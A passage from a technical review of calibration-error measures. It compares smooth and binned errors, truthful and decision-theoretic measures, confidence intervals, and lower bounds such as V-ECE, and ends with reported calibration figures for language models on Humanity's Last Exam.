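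Błasiok and colleagues prove that this kind of gap is unavoidable for any measure calculated from scores and outcomes alone. Such a measure may be consistent with a distance of d² when the true distance is of order d. They therefore also define a *lower distance*, the smallest distance compatible with the scores and outcomes. Using it amounts to assuming that facts about each case could have settled the outcome. The true distance is at most four times the square root of the lower distance.

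### Smooth calibration error

The lower distance is closely related to an older measure that is easier to calculate. The true calibration error is the largest possible average of

w(s)(y − s)

where w gives each score a weight between −1 and 1. The best choice is 1 wherever events happen more often than forecast and −1 wherever they happen less often. *Smooth calibration error*, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008 under another name, adds one restriction: the weights at two scores can differ by no more than the distance between the scores.

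In the rain example, the weights at 49% and 51% can differ by at most 0.02. The average is 0.245 times that difference, so the smooth error is 0.0049 instead of 0.49. The table gives the smooth error for several forecasters with unlimited data. The alternating errors are those from earlier sections, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Forecaster | True calibration error | Smooth calibration error |
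| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% every day, rain on half of days | 0 | 0 |
| 49% on dry days, 51% on wet days | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| 45% and 55%, events half the time at both | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Errors of 5 points, alternating over ten bands | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Every score 5 points too high | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Błasiok and colleagues prove that the smooth error is between half the lower distance and twice the lower distance. Whatever the calibration curve looks like, estimating either quantity to within ε takes a number of cases proportional to 1/ε², the same rate as for estimating a single frequency.

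The smooth error also has a low noise floor. For a perfect forecaster with 1,000 scores near 0.8, the weights are nearly constant, so the smooth error is close to the absolute value of the average gap. It averages about 0.010, compared with 0.039 for the 15-bin error. But the averaging also reduces real errors, and for the forecaster with alternating errors, the smooth error is a twentieth of the true error.

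*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) turns these results into a test. Given n cases, the test should accept a perfectly calibrated forecaster and reject one whose lower distance is at least ε, each with probability at least two-thirds. Either result is acceptable when the lower distance is between 0 and ε. Taking a majority vote over repeated tests on fresh samples makes mistakes rarer. The paper shows that no test can meet these requirements if ε is much smaller than 1/√n, and that a test based on the smooth error works down to that limit, apart from a constant factor.

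Finding the best weights for n cases is a linear programme with a constraint for every pair of scores. Hu and colleagues observed that once the scores are sorted, only the constraints on neighbouring pairs are needed, because weights that satisfy those also satisfy the rest. The remaining problem is equivalent to a minimum-cost flow problem on a simple network, which their algorithm solves in time proportional to n log² n. General-purpose methods take at least n² steps.

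The paper also proves that the corresponding tests for some binned and smoothed versions of ECE need about 1/ε^2.5 cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the detectable error takes 5.7 times as many cases, rather than four times as many. This comparison should be made with care because an ε of 0.01 means something different for each measure.

### Do the jumps occur in practice?

Chidambaram and colleagues proposed a smaller change, which is to add random noise to each score on the log-odds scale and calculate the calibration error of the noisy scores. The noise makes neighbouring scores overlap, so the error becomes continuous. If the noise has scale σ, the estimate from n cases is off by an amount of order 1/√(nσ), so less noise requires more data for the same accuracy. As n grows, the estimate approaches the true calibration error if σ shrinks slowly enough and the log-odds have reasonably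 smooth distributions among both events and non-events.

The first test used 1,000 artificial cases like those in the rain example, with scores just above and below 50%. As the number of bins increased from 1 to 100, the binned error kept jumping between about 0 and 1/2. The smoothed version stayed near 0 unless σ was large.

By contrast, for three real networks on each of the two CIFAR datasets, the binned error hardly changed with the number of bins and closely matched the smoothed version, and both measures agreed on which network was best calibrated. Results for a range of ImageNet networks were similar. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the flaws of ECE may not matter much in practice, which would help explain why researchers still use it.

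This is good evidence that the choice between these two measures makes little difference for image classifiers, but weaker evidence that either is close to the true calibration error. Both average over neighbouring scores, so an error that changes sign quickly from score to score would cancel out in both.

### The exact distance is hard to compute and to estimate

The smooth error and the lower distance are used in place of the distance from calibration because that distance is hard to work with, both computationally and statistically, as Qiao (2026) shows in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*.

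Qiao pictures each possible case as a weight on a line from 0 to 1, placed at its score. Calibrating the forecaster means sliding the weights until, at every occupied point, the average true probability of the cases there equals the position. The size of the change is each weight times the distance it moves, added up over all the weights. Every calibrated forecaster comes from dividing the cases into groups and moving each group to its average true probability, and ten cases can be divided in 115,975 ways.

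If all cases are equally common and every outcome is settled in advance, an algorithm can find the best grouping in time proportional to the fourth power of the number of possible cases. If either condition fails, finding the exact answer is *NP-hard*, meaning that no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Qiao also gives an approximation method, but its running time grows very quickly as the required precision increases.

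When the distance is estimated from a sample, avoiding an overestimate and avoiding an underestimate are not equally hard. With a number of cases proportional to 1/ε³, the estimate will almost certainly not exceed the true distance by more than ε. For ε = 0.05, that is 8,000 cases times a constant. The required number doesn't depend on how many different cases are possible, and it can't be reduced by more than a constant factor unless very few are possible.

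The sample distance can still be far too low. Guarding against errors in both directions takes at least about √N/ε cases, where N is the number of possible inputs. This is because, to learn whether the outcomes for the forecaster who says 45% and 55% are coin tosses or determined by the input, we would have to see the same input at least twice and check whether the outcome changed. With a million equally common inputs, it takes nearly 1,200 random draws to have a 50% chance of a repeat. Exact repeats almost never happen with photographs or patient records.

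### Why honest forecasters can look worse

Sampling noise creates another problem for anyone who uses a calibration measure to judge forecasters. It can reward them for hiding what they know.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example with T independent events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. One forecaster knows and reports these probabilities, while another, who knows nothing about individual events, always reports 0.5. Both are perfectly calibrated in the population. We calculate ECE by grouping only cases with identical scores.

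The uninformed forecaster has a single group of all T cases, so the measured error is just the noise in one frequency, of order 1/√T. With 1,000 events it averages 0.013. The honest forecaster's scores are all different, so each group contains one case and its gap is |y − s|. Each score is between 1/3 and 2/3, at least 1/3 away from both 0 and 1, so the measured error is at least 1/3 for any outcomes and any T. It averages 0.48. Even a miscalibrated forecaster who always says 0.51 gets a much lower measured error, averaging 0.015.

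Grouping nearby scores makes the difference smaller but doesn't remove it. For the same reason, identical scores looked four times better calibrated than varied ones in the earlier comparison of recalibration methods. More generally, Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every score with the average score never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. This holds for ECE, its binned variants, smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration. However, smooth calibration error comes close to rewarding honest forecasts when they are all made in advance.

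### A measure that rewards the true probabilities

A measure is *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimises its expected value by reporting them. The Brier score is truthful, but it doesn't go to zero for a calibrated forecaster as data accumulate. Hartline and colleagues constructed a measure that does both, the *averaged two-bin calibration error*:

1. Draw a boundary q at random between 0 and 1, and split the cases into those with scores below q and those with scores of q or more.
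2. In each group, add up the gaps y − s and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by T², where T is the number of cases.
4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

The four cases used earlier to illustrate the cumulative sum have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0 and 1. If q is between 0.4 and 0.6, the gaps below it add up to −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4 and the gaps above it to −0.4, so the squares of these two sums add up to 0.32. The squares add up to 0.08 if q is between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, and to 0 otherwise. Each of these three ranges has a width of 0.2, so the average over q is 0.2 × (0.08 + 0.32 + 0.08) = 0.096. Dividing by 4² gives 0.006.

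The measure is truthful because variances add. Let p be the true probability of each event. For a fixed boundary, the squared total in a group averages

(Σ(p − s))² + Σ p(1 − p)

Adding the two groups gives the forecaster's squared errors plus Σ p(1 − p) over all the cases. The first part is zero if every score equals the true probability. The second is the same however the cases are split, so the forecaster can't reduce it by changing the scores.

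Murphy's reliability term divides each group's squared total by both the group's size and T. A case in a small group therefore contributes more noise than one in a large group, and a forecaster can lower the term's expected value by using fewer distinct scores. Dividing each squared total by T² instead removes this incentive.

In the example with 1,000 events, the two-bin error averages 0.00024 for the honest forecaster, 0.00025 for the one who always says 0.5 and 0.00035 for the one who always says 0.51. The ranking is now correct, but the first two averages differ by only 4%. The measure varies far more than that from one sample to the next, so a single test set would often rank those two forecasters in the wrong order. This is reasonable for a measure of calibration, since both are calibrated.

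Calculating the measure also takes only one pass through the sorted cases, because the two totals for a given boundary are the cumulative sum up to that score and the sum over the remaining cases. An approximate version doesn't need a full sort and gives the first calibration test whose running time is proportional to the number of cases. A variant with absolute values instead of squares is always between one third and three times the lower distance.

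### Forecasts made one at a time

Truthfulness is harder to achieve if a forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, describe a sequence with three equal blocks: fair coin tosses, then events that never happen, then events that always happen. Suppose each block has 100 events and 54 of the tosses come up heads. A forecaster who knows the pattern and says 50%, then 0%, then 100% has an ECE of 0.04/3 = 0.013. One who keeps saying 50% for the first eight events of the second block, despite knowing they will not happen, has 54 successes in 108 forecasts at 50%, and an ECE of 0.

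Gokul and colleagues prove that no sequential measure can be exactly truthful if it also goes to zero for calibrated forecasters and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones. Their simplest argument uses n coin tosses followed by n events that are certain to happen, and a measure that ignores the order of the forecasts. If every toss comes up tails, an honest forecaster has n failures at 50% and looks badly miscalibrated. Forecasting 50% for the certain events as well would give n successes and n failures at 50%, which looks perfectly calibrated. All tails has a probability of only 1 in 2ⁿ, but an exactly truthful measure must reward honesty even then. The general proof also covers measures that depend on the order.

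Since the opportunity to gain by lying can be this rare, near-truthfulness is possible. The paper's construction starts from an existing measure, such as the smooth calibration error, and subtracts a threshold τ for sampling error:

max(measured error − τ, 0)

It requires a condition called *uniform completeness*. Whatever the true probabilities are, an honest forecaster's expected penalty (the excess over τ) must be at most η times the average outcome variance, and both τ and η must shrink to zero as T grows. The variance is never more than 1/4, so this expected penalty is at most η/4. Penalties can't be negative, so a forecaster can gain at most η/4 by being dishonest.

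The subtraction leaves many forecasters tied at zero, so a second step adds the Brier score multiplied by a small weight λ. No forecaster's expected Brier score can be lower than the average outcome variance, so the honest forecaster's expected penalty is within a factor of 1 + η/λ of the best possible.

For smooth calibration error, one valid choice when T is large enough is τ = T^(−1/4) with η = exp(−√T/32). With a million forecasts, η is about 3 in 100 trillion, so a forecaster gains practically nothing by lying. But the threshold τ is 0.032, while the smooth error of a perfect forecaster would typically be below 0.001. The measure is nearly perfectly truthful because it ignores real errors much larger than the noise. A smaller threshold is possible, but it makes η larger.

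### Errors that matter to a decision

Critics of the distance-based measures object that small changes in a score can matter a lot to the people who use it. Suppose the forecaster from the first example nudges the forecasts the other way, to 51% on dry days and 49% on wet days. The smooth error is again only 0.005, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% will make the wrong choice every day.

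Qiao and Zhao (2025) note in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that neither the smooth error nor the distance from calibration limits such losses. They propose an alternative, *step calibration error*, that does. Divided by the number of cases, it equals the maximum absolute value of the cumulative sum, which Tygert had proposed for other reasons. This value is 0.255 for the umbrella example.

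A measure that limits decision losses this strictly has to jump when scores cross a threshold, because decisions change abruptly there. Qiao and Zhao prove that no such measure can be truthful in sequential forecasting if it gives a low error to someone who predicts 50% for fair coin flips. The conflict largely disappears if small random disturbances affect the true probabilities, so that a forecaster can't rely on them having exact values. A version of the step error calculated on random subsets of the cases is then close to truthful.

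*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the losses of people who act on forecasts. *Swap regret* is how much more a person could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, for example by leaving the umbrella at home whenever the forecast had led them to take it. The largest swap regret over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1 is at most twice the true calibration error. But this maximum has the same problem when scores never repeat. It is then at least 1/9 on any sample, however large, for an honest forecaster with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3.

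Under the new definitions, people can therefore round a forecast before acting on it. In the umbrella example, someone who rounds to the nearest 10% sees 50% every day, takes the same action every day and is right half the time. No other rule based on the rounded forecast would do better.

Even with rounding, any measure that limits swap regret has an error of at least order 1/√T on a sample of T cases. The proof needs only fair coins:

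1. A forecaster gives every toss a 50% chance of heads. This is perfectly calibrated.
2. A person guesses each toss and earns 1 for a correct guess. Since the forecast never changes, any rule must choose one side, say tails, with a probability of at least 1/2.
3. With a probability of at least 1/3, the share of heads in the sample exceeds 1/2 by an amount of order 1/√T.
4. On that sample, switching from tails to heads would have earned more, again by an amount of order 1/√T.
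5. The measure has to be at least as large as this regret, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

With 100 tosses, for example, there is a 38% chance of at least 52 heads. In that case, always guessing tails earns at most 0.48 per toss, while always guessing heads earns at least 0.52. The bound applies to a measure calculated directly on the sample, without correcting for noise.

The table compares the measures by this standard. The last column shows how fast each measure's value for a perfect forecaster shrinks as the number of cases grows, ignoring constant factors.

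| Measure | Limits swap regret? | Value for a perfect forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest swap regret | Yes, without rounding | Need not shrink |
| Smooth calibration error | No | 1/T^(1/2) |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | Yes, with rounding | 1/T^(1/4) |
| Binned calibration error, about T^(1/3) bins | Yes, with rounding | 1/T^(1/3) |
| Soft-binned decision loss | Yes, with rounding | (log T)/T^(1/2) |

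The paper introduces the last measure, which randomly rounds each score up or down to a multiple of 1/m, keeping the average unchanged, and then approximates the largest swap regret of the rounded scores. It ignores errors no larger than the rounding could cause. The number m is the power of two that best balances the remaining loss against the rounding error 1/m.

In the paper's simulations, this measure usually had the smallest standard deviation of the four compared, but its values were often smaller too, so it wasn't necessarily more precise relative to its size. In one setting it was 0.036 with a standard deviation of 0.006, while the binned error was 0.117 with a standard deviation of 0.015. For a forecaster fitted by logistic regression, the smooth error was the only one of the four that did not closely follow the regret of a person making a threshold decision.

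The newer measures are also harder to interpret than ECE, which is an average gap in percentage points. A smooth error of 0.0025 could come from scores that are all 5 points off in alternating directions, or from scores that are all a quarter of a point too high. The two-bin error is in squared units, and its size has no simple meaning for a single score.

Błasiok and colleagues suggest that people who want to keep using bins add the width of the widest bin to the binned error. With enough data to ignore noise, this sum is never less than the distance from calibration. For example, with 15 equal bins and a binned error of 0.02, the distance is at most 0.087. The bin width contributes 0.067 of that, and narrower bins would reduce it but increase the noise.

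## Confidence intervals for the amount of miscalibration, from 2024

Someone who relies on a forecaster usually wants to know how large the calibration error could be, and a test of whether the error is zero doesn't show that. The confidence bands for the whole calibration curve do show it, but they are very wide unless there are thousands of cases. An interval for the average error can be narrower because it has to cover only one number.

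A confidence interval for the amount of miscalibration is still harder to build than a test for perfect calibration. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, each score is the true probability of its outcome, so an analyst can simulate outcomes to find the distribution of any metric. If the average error is 5 percentage points, infinitely many calibration curves are possible, and the estimate is noisier under some than under others. The size of the noise also changes abruptly at zero error.

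### What happens at zero

Sun and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2024, explain the change with a simpler problem. Suppose we estimate a mean θ by X, which is normal with standard deviation 1/√n, and square it to estimate θ². If e is the error in X, then

X² = θ² + 2θe + e²

The term 2θe has standard deviation 2|θ|/√n, while e² has mean 1/n and standard deviation √2/n. If θ isn't zero, 2θe dominates in large samples, so X² is roughly normal and its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. (The paper gives the limiting variance of √n(X² − θ²) as 2, but it should be 4θ².) If θ is zero, only e² remains, so X² has a skewed distribution and its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With n = 10,000, the standard deviation of X² is 0.01 for θ = 0.5 and 0.00014 for θ = 0.

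An estimate of the squared calibration error behaves the same way. The table gives the approximate standard deviation of this estimate, after subtracting the expected noise, for 15 equal-width bins and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Cases | Perfect calibration | Every score off by 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00042 |
| 100,000 | 0.000010 | 0.00013 |

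Ten times as many cases cut the standard deviation tenfold for the perfect forecaster, but only three- or fourfold for the other.

### Two standard deviations for one estimate

Sun and colleagues estimate the squared error by multiplying the gaps y − s of every pair of different cases in a bin:

T = (1/n) Σ [1/(n_b − 1)] Σ (y_i − s_i)(y_j − s_j)

The inner sum runs over all ordered pairs in bin b, and bins with a single case contribute nothing. This is T-Cal's statistic with n_b − 1 in place of n_b, which removes a small remaining bias.

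For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, each bin contributes a variance of about 2s²(1 − s)²/n² to T, however many cases it holds. Adding this up over bins of width w gives T a standard deviation of σ₀/(n√w), where

σ₀² = 2∫s²(1 − s)² ds

If the scores cover the whole range from 0 to 1, σ₀² is 1/15. When there are many bins, T is approximately normal because it is a sum of many nearly independent contributions.

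For a miscalibrated forecaster, T has standard deviation σ₁/√n, where δ = c(s) − s and

σ₁² = Var(δ²) + 4E[δ²c(1 − c)]

The first part comes from which cases happen to be in the sample, and the second from the noise in their outcomes. The analyst estimates σ₁² by using each bin's observed gap and variance in place of δ and c(1 − c).

With a small error and a modest sample, neither formula is accurate. For 1,000 cases that are all off by 5 points, σ₁/√n is 0.0013, but the actual standard deviation is 0.0016 because the noise that remains at zero error still contributes. However, noise in the observed gaps also inflates the estimate of σ₁, adding about twice the variance that the formula leaves out. In small samples the interval therefore tends to be too wide, which is safer than being too narrow.

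### Building the interval

For a 95% interval, the method works as follows:

1. Replace T by zero if it is negative, since a squared error can't be.
2. Set the upper limit at T plus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the estimate of σ₁/√n.
3. For the lower limit, keep a candidate value t if a miss at least as large as T − t would happen more than 5% of the time.
4. Decide separately whether to include zero. Include it if T is below 1.645σ₀/(n√w).
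5. Take square roots to convert the limits to percentage points.

In step 3, if t is less than half of T, an estimate as far below t as T is above it would be negative, which step 1 rules out. Only overestimates count, so the limit is 1.645 standard errors below T instead of 1.96.

With 15 equal-width bins covering the whole scale, σ₀² and w are both 1/15, so σ₀/√w is 1. For 1,000 cases, the threshold in step 4 is therefore 1.645/1,000, or about 0.0016. The interval includes zero unless the estimated error, measured as the square root of the average squared gap, is more than about 4 percentage points. This error is at least as large as the average absolute gap. The table shows three possible results, with standard errors typical of evenly spread scores.

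| Squared estimate T | Standard error | 95% interval for the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0010 | 0.0016 | 0 to 0.064 |
| 0.0020 | 0.0018 | 0 to 0.074, excluding 0 itself |
| 0.0050 | 0.0023 | 0.035 to 0.098 |

The interval in the middle row excludes an error of exactly zero but includes an error of a hundredth of a point, although no one could distinguish the two with a sample of 1,000 cases. This happens because step 4 uses the standard deviation for perfect calibration, 0.0010, while step 3 uses the larger standard error of 0.0018. It is safer to read such a result as weak evidence of miscalibration.

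The threshold in step 4 is also approximate. Even with 15 well-filled bins, T is somewhat skewed and exceeds the threshold about 6 or 7% of the time for a perfect forecaster. If some bins are empty, the threshold is too high. For example, if 1,000 scores near 0.8 fill only two of the 15 bins, the correct threshold is about 0.0006, so the interval from step 4 would include zero far too often. Finding the threshold with consistency resampling would avoid both problems.

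### Smoothness and the number of bins

The interval's guarantee holds as the number of cases grows, provided the calibration curve is smooth. In the notation used for T-Cal, the error must be Hölder smooth with some h between 0 and 1. The scores must also occur throughout the range, and the expected number of cases in every bin must grow.

The number of bins B must grow more slowly than the number of cases n, so that each bin holds enough cases. It must also grow faster than n^(1/(4h)), because errors cancel within bins and lower the estimate by up to about B^(−2h), which must be small compared with the interval's width of about 1/√n. If h is 1/4 or less, no number of bins meets both conditions. For a Lipschitz error (h = 1), B must grow faster than n^(1/4), which is 5.6 for 1,000 cases and 10 for 10,000. These are growth rates with unknown constants, so they don't show whether 15 bins are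 enough for a particular dataset.

If the number of bins grows too slowly, the interval still covers the binned error that unlimited data would give, but that binned error may be well below the true error.

### Why the bootstrap fails near zero

Most researchers who put error bars on a calibration error use the bootstrap, which resamples the score-outcome pairs. The same method gives error bars around the observed frequencies on a reliability diagram.

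The pairwise estimate works because two different cases have independent noise. But two draws in a bootstrap sample can be copies of the same case, and the product for that pair is then (y − s)², which is never negative. In a bin of n_b cases, this happens for about one pair in n_b, which adds back almost exactly the noise that the correction removed.

For the perfect forecaster with 1,000 scores near 0.8 in 15 equally filled bins, the corrected estimates average zero over repeated datasets. The same estimates computed on bootstrap resamples average 15 × 0.16/1,000 = 0.0024, which is the square of an error of about 5 percentage points. As a result, the 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero about a third of the time instead of 5%. With 50 bins, it would almost always exclude zero. The bootstrap works much better when the true error is large, because the noise added by resampling is then small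 by comparison.

Sun and colleagues compared their interval with the bootstrap and two other general methods. *Subsampling* recalculates the estimate on small subsets and rescales the results, which requires knowing how fast the noise shrinks as the sample grows. *HulC* splits the data into batches and takes the range of the batch estimates. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the range of five batches misses the true value only when all five are too high or all five are too low. The probability of this is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. With 100 cases, however, each of the five batches has only 20.

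The simulations used 1,000 datasets of 100 cases for each size of error, and the target coverage was 90%. Two of the three set-ups had two classes, and the true log-odds were the forecaster's log-odds multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. The third had ten classes, and the two highest probabilities were checked.

The new intervals contained the true error about as often as intended, or more often. Bootstrap intervals contained it well under 90% of the time when the error was small. Subsampling and HulC reached 90% coverage but gave wider intervals, especially for small errors, and so had less power to detect miscalibration. The new intervals had about the same power as T-Cal. Changing the number of bins rarely mattered, but coverage fell below 90% with 10 bins when most scores were close to 1.

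### Images, patients and language models

On CIFAR-100, Sun and colleagues calculated 90% intervals for the probability of the top class, using bins of width 0.02.

| Method | DenseNet | ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No recalibration | 19.6% to 21.1% | 19.5% to 21.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.3% to 6.0% | 4.9% to 6.6% |
| Focal loss | 6.8% to 8.4% | 5.3% to 7.0% |
| Matrix scaling | 37.5% to 39.1% | 37.2% to 38.8% |

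*Focal loss* gives more weight in training to the examples the network classifies poorly. *Matrix scaling* is a more flexible version of temperature scaling, and here it nearly doubled the error. For DenseNet, the intervals for temperature scaling and focal loss don't overlap, which is good evidence that temperature scaling calibrated it better. For ResNet they overlap, but that doesn't show the two methods are equally good. Both were tested on the same images, so an interval for the difference between them could be more informative.

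On the easier CIFAR-10, some estimated calibration errors were close to the threshold below which the confidence interval includes zero, about 1.5% for 10,000 images. ResNet with temperature scaling had an estimated error of 1.83%, and its interval was one of the odd ones that extend down to zero but exclude it.

In another experiment, the test data included varying shares of training images. The estimated calibration error fell as that share rose and was almost zero with training images alone, because the network had learned to give the right answers on those images probabilities close to 1. A confidence interval calculated from such data can be narrow and still entirely miss the calibration error on new images.

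For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval was 3.0% to 11.3%, and the new interval was 0 to 8.3%. The estimate lies near the bottom of the bootstrap interval, as expected if the bootstrap reintroduces noise. The paper treats the new interval as a sign that the model is not miscalibrated, but an error of 8 percentage points is also consistent with the data.

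Sun and colleagues also asked four open language models to state their confidence in their answers to the 100 business-ethics questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. With 20 bins, the ordinary ECE was 37% for Llama 2 (7B), 14% for Llama 3 (8B), 9% for Qwen 3 (8B) and 7% for Qwen 3 (14B). Only the interval for Llama 2 excluded zero. With only 100 questions, a 90% interval includes zero unless the estimated error is above about 12%, so the other three models could still be substantially miscalibrated. If the models mostly stated a few round numbers, many bins were empty and the 12% threshold is too high.

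### Intervals for the absolute error

The absolute error is harder still, because |x| has a corner at zero. Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, round off the corner. For a gap x, their method amounts to replacing |x| by

x × tanh(βx)

where a larger β gives a sharper corner. With β = 100, a gap of 0.05 stays at 0.05 to three decimal places, a gap of 0.005 becomes 0.0023, and a gap of zero stays at zero. An older smoothing function would turn a gap of zero into 0.007. If β grows at the right speed and the estimate of the calibration curve is accurate enough, the smoothed estimate is approximately normal around the true error. But the smoothed function is flat at zero, so for a perfectly calibrated forecaster the main noise term vanishes, as it does for θ².

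### A lower bound from held-out cases

Berta and colleagues, who proved that no estimate of the absolute error is unbiased, designed V-ECE so that its bias has a known direction. It relies on the fact, used earlier for smooth calibration error, that the average of w(s)(y − s) equals the true error if w is 1 or −1 according to the direction of the error at each score. V-ECE learns these signs from one part of the data and uses them on another:

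1. Split the cases into five parts.
2. Fit a recalibration curve g to four of them.
3. In the remaining part, average y − s over the cases, reversing its sign wherever g(s) is below s.
4. Repeat until each part has been the remaining one, and average the five results.

The curve g was fitted without the outcomes in the remaining part, so y − s still averages c(s) − s there. On average, a case contributes |c(s) − s| if g is on the same side of s as c(s), and −|c(s) − s| if it is on the other side. The expected result therefore can't exceed the true error, whatever the calibration curve looks like and however bad g is.

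The ordinary ECE also uses a sign for each bin, but the sign comes from the same outcomes that are then averaged, which causes its noise floor. For the perfect forecaster with 1,000 scores near 0.8, that floor is 0.039, whereas V-ECE has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.013.

Berta and colleagues describe the calculation as measuring how much a loss improves when g(s) replaces s. For the squared error, the loss is the Brier score. They prove that no single loss of this kind gives the absolute error, so they use a different loss for each score.

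The curve g has to be much more accurate for the squared error than for the absolute error. Suppose s is 0.85, c(s) is 0.80 and g(s) is 0.74. The estimate of the absolute error still averages the correct value, 0.05, because 0.74 and 0.80 are both below 0.85. The estimate of the squared error averages 0.05² − 0.06² = −0.0011, but the true value is 0.0025.

The bound can also be very loose. If the error alternates between 5 points too high and 5 points too low across ten score bands, a simple logistic curve gets only about half the signs right, and V-ECE averages close to zero. V-ECE therefore defaults to a more flexible curve, which starts with temperature scaling and corrects it with decision trees.

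### How V-ECE compares with other estimators

The benchmark compared 17 estimators, including several versions of V-ECE, on 176 real two-class classifiers with redrawn outcomes. The table shows results for the absolute error. Its second column is the total size of the mistakes divided by the total true error.

| Estimator | Relative mistake | Median estimate ÷ true error | Estimates that were too high |
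| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-ECE | 22% | 0.84 | 27% |
| ECE, 15 equally filled bins | 28% | 1.21 | 75% |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 34% | 1.33 | 88% |
| Distance to an isotonic curve | 34% | 1.40 | 93% |
| Distance to a kernel-smoothed curve | 88% | 2.20 | 97% |

A version of V-ECE with a three-parameter curve did slightly but significantly better than the default version. The paper is inconsistent about how the ECE with equally filled bins compares with V-ECE. The two are statistically tied according to the main text, but the ECE is significantly worse according to the detailed results.

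The kernel result is a reason for caution about guarantees that hold only in large samples. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, show that the bias of an estimator closely related to the kernel one shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But with the roughly 1,000 to 10,000 cases in these test sets, the kernel estimate was still typically more than twice the true error.

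For the squared error, the detailed results show no significant difference between V-ECE and the meteorologists' bias correction, although the main text says V-ECE did better. Both had a relative error of 25%, but the correction's median estimate was 97% of the true value, compared with 48% for V-ECE. The older, much simpler correction therefore seems at least as good for two classes and squared gaps. V-ECE's advantage is clearer with more than two classes, where it was the most accurate of five estimators.

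### Why this is not a confidence interval

V-ECE is a lower bound in expectation, meaning that its average over many datasets is no higher than the true miscalibration. In any one dataset it can be too high, as it was 27% of the time in the benchmark, and for a perfect forecaster it is above zero about half the time. A 95% lower confidence limit would be too high at most 5% of the time. V-ECE also gives no upper limit.

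Berta and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero. This never makes an individual estimate worse, but it can raise the average estimate beyond its bound. For the perfect forecaster above, the average rises from zero to about 0.005.

An analyst can get a lower confidence limit fairly easily from a single split of the data. Once g is fixed, the held-out terms are independent, so the analyst can subtract 1.645 standard errors from their average. With 1,000 held-out cases, an estimate of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.013, the limit is about 0.03. This method requires no assumption about the calibration curve.

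An upper limit does need one, because a more flexible curve than g might always reveal more error. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, avoid this by changing the forecaster. They add a little random noise to each score, which makes the calibration curve of the noisy scores smooth. With noise on a scale of 1/64, the slope of that curve can't exceed 32. They then fit a smooth curve to part of the data, measure its distance from the diagonal on the rest, and add allowances for smoothing and sampling error. The result is at least as large as the true error with a chosen probability, for any number of cases.

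Noise of this size hardly affected how well three classifiers of film reviews, spam and photographs separated the two classes. But the upper limit applies only to the noisy scores, and with a slope of 32, the true frequency can still change by 32 points when the score changes by one. Ciosek and colleagues therefore needed about 10 million cases to bring the limit within 1 or 2 percentage points of the true error. In theory, halving that distance takes eight times as many cases. If the curve never falls, they can set a limit without adding noise, but halving the distance takes 16 times as many cases.

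They also tried the ordinary ECE on four artificial calibration curves. It was very competitive with the guaranteed limits on three of them but badly wrong on the fourth, where more data did not help.

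## Calibration figures for language models in 2025 and 2026

Developers and researchers now publish calibration errors for many language models, usually as a single number with no confidence interval. Some of the best-known errors are so large that sampling noise hardly matters. The differences between models are often much smaller, and many of them could be due to chance.

### Humanity's Last Exam

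The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert-level questions, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The final version has 2,500 questions. Scale Labs takes each model's stated confidence as its score and reports the square root of the average squared gap. It calculates this with the default settings of a published program, which put about 100 answers in each of 25 bins.

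With 100 answers per bin, the squared noise floor is the average of s(1 − s) divided by 100. For a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy a, that average can't exceed a(1 − a), so the floor is at most 5 percentage points. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures for 1 May 2026, without confidence intervals. The table below repeats those figures and adds a last column with the highest possible floor.

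| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Noise floor, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 5.0% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 4.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 4.3% |

All five models are clearly miscalibrated. Sampling noise adds to the squared error, so a noise floor of 5 points raises an error of 50 points by only about a quarter of a point.

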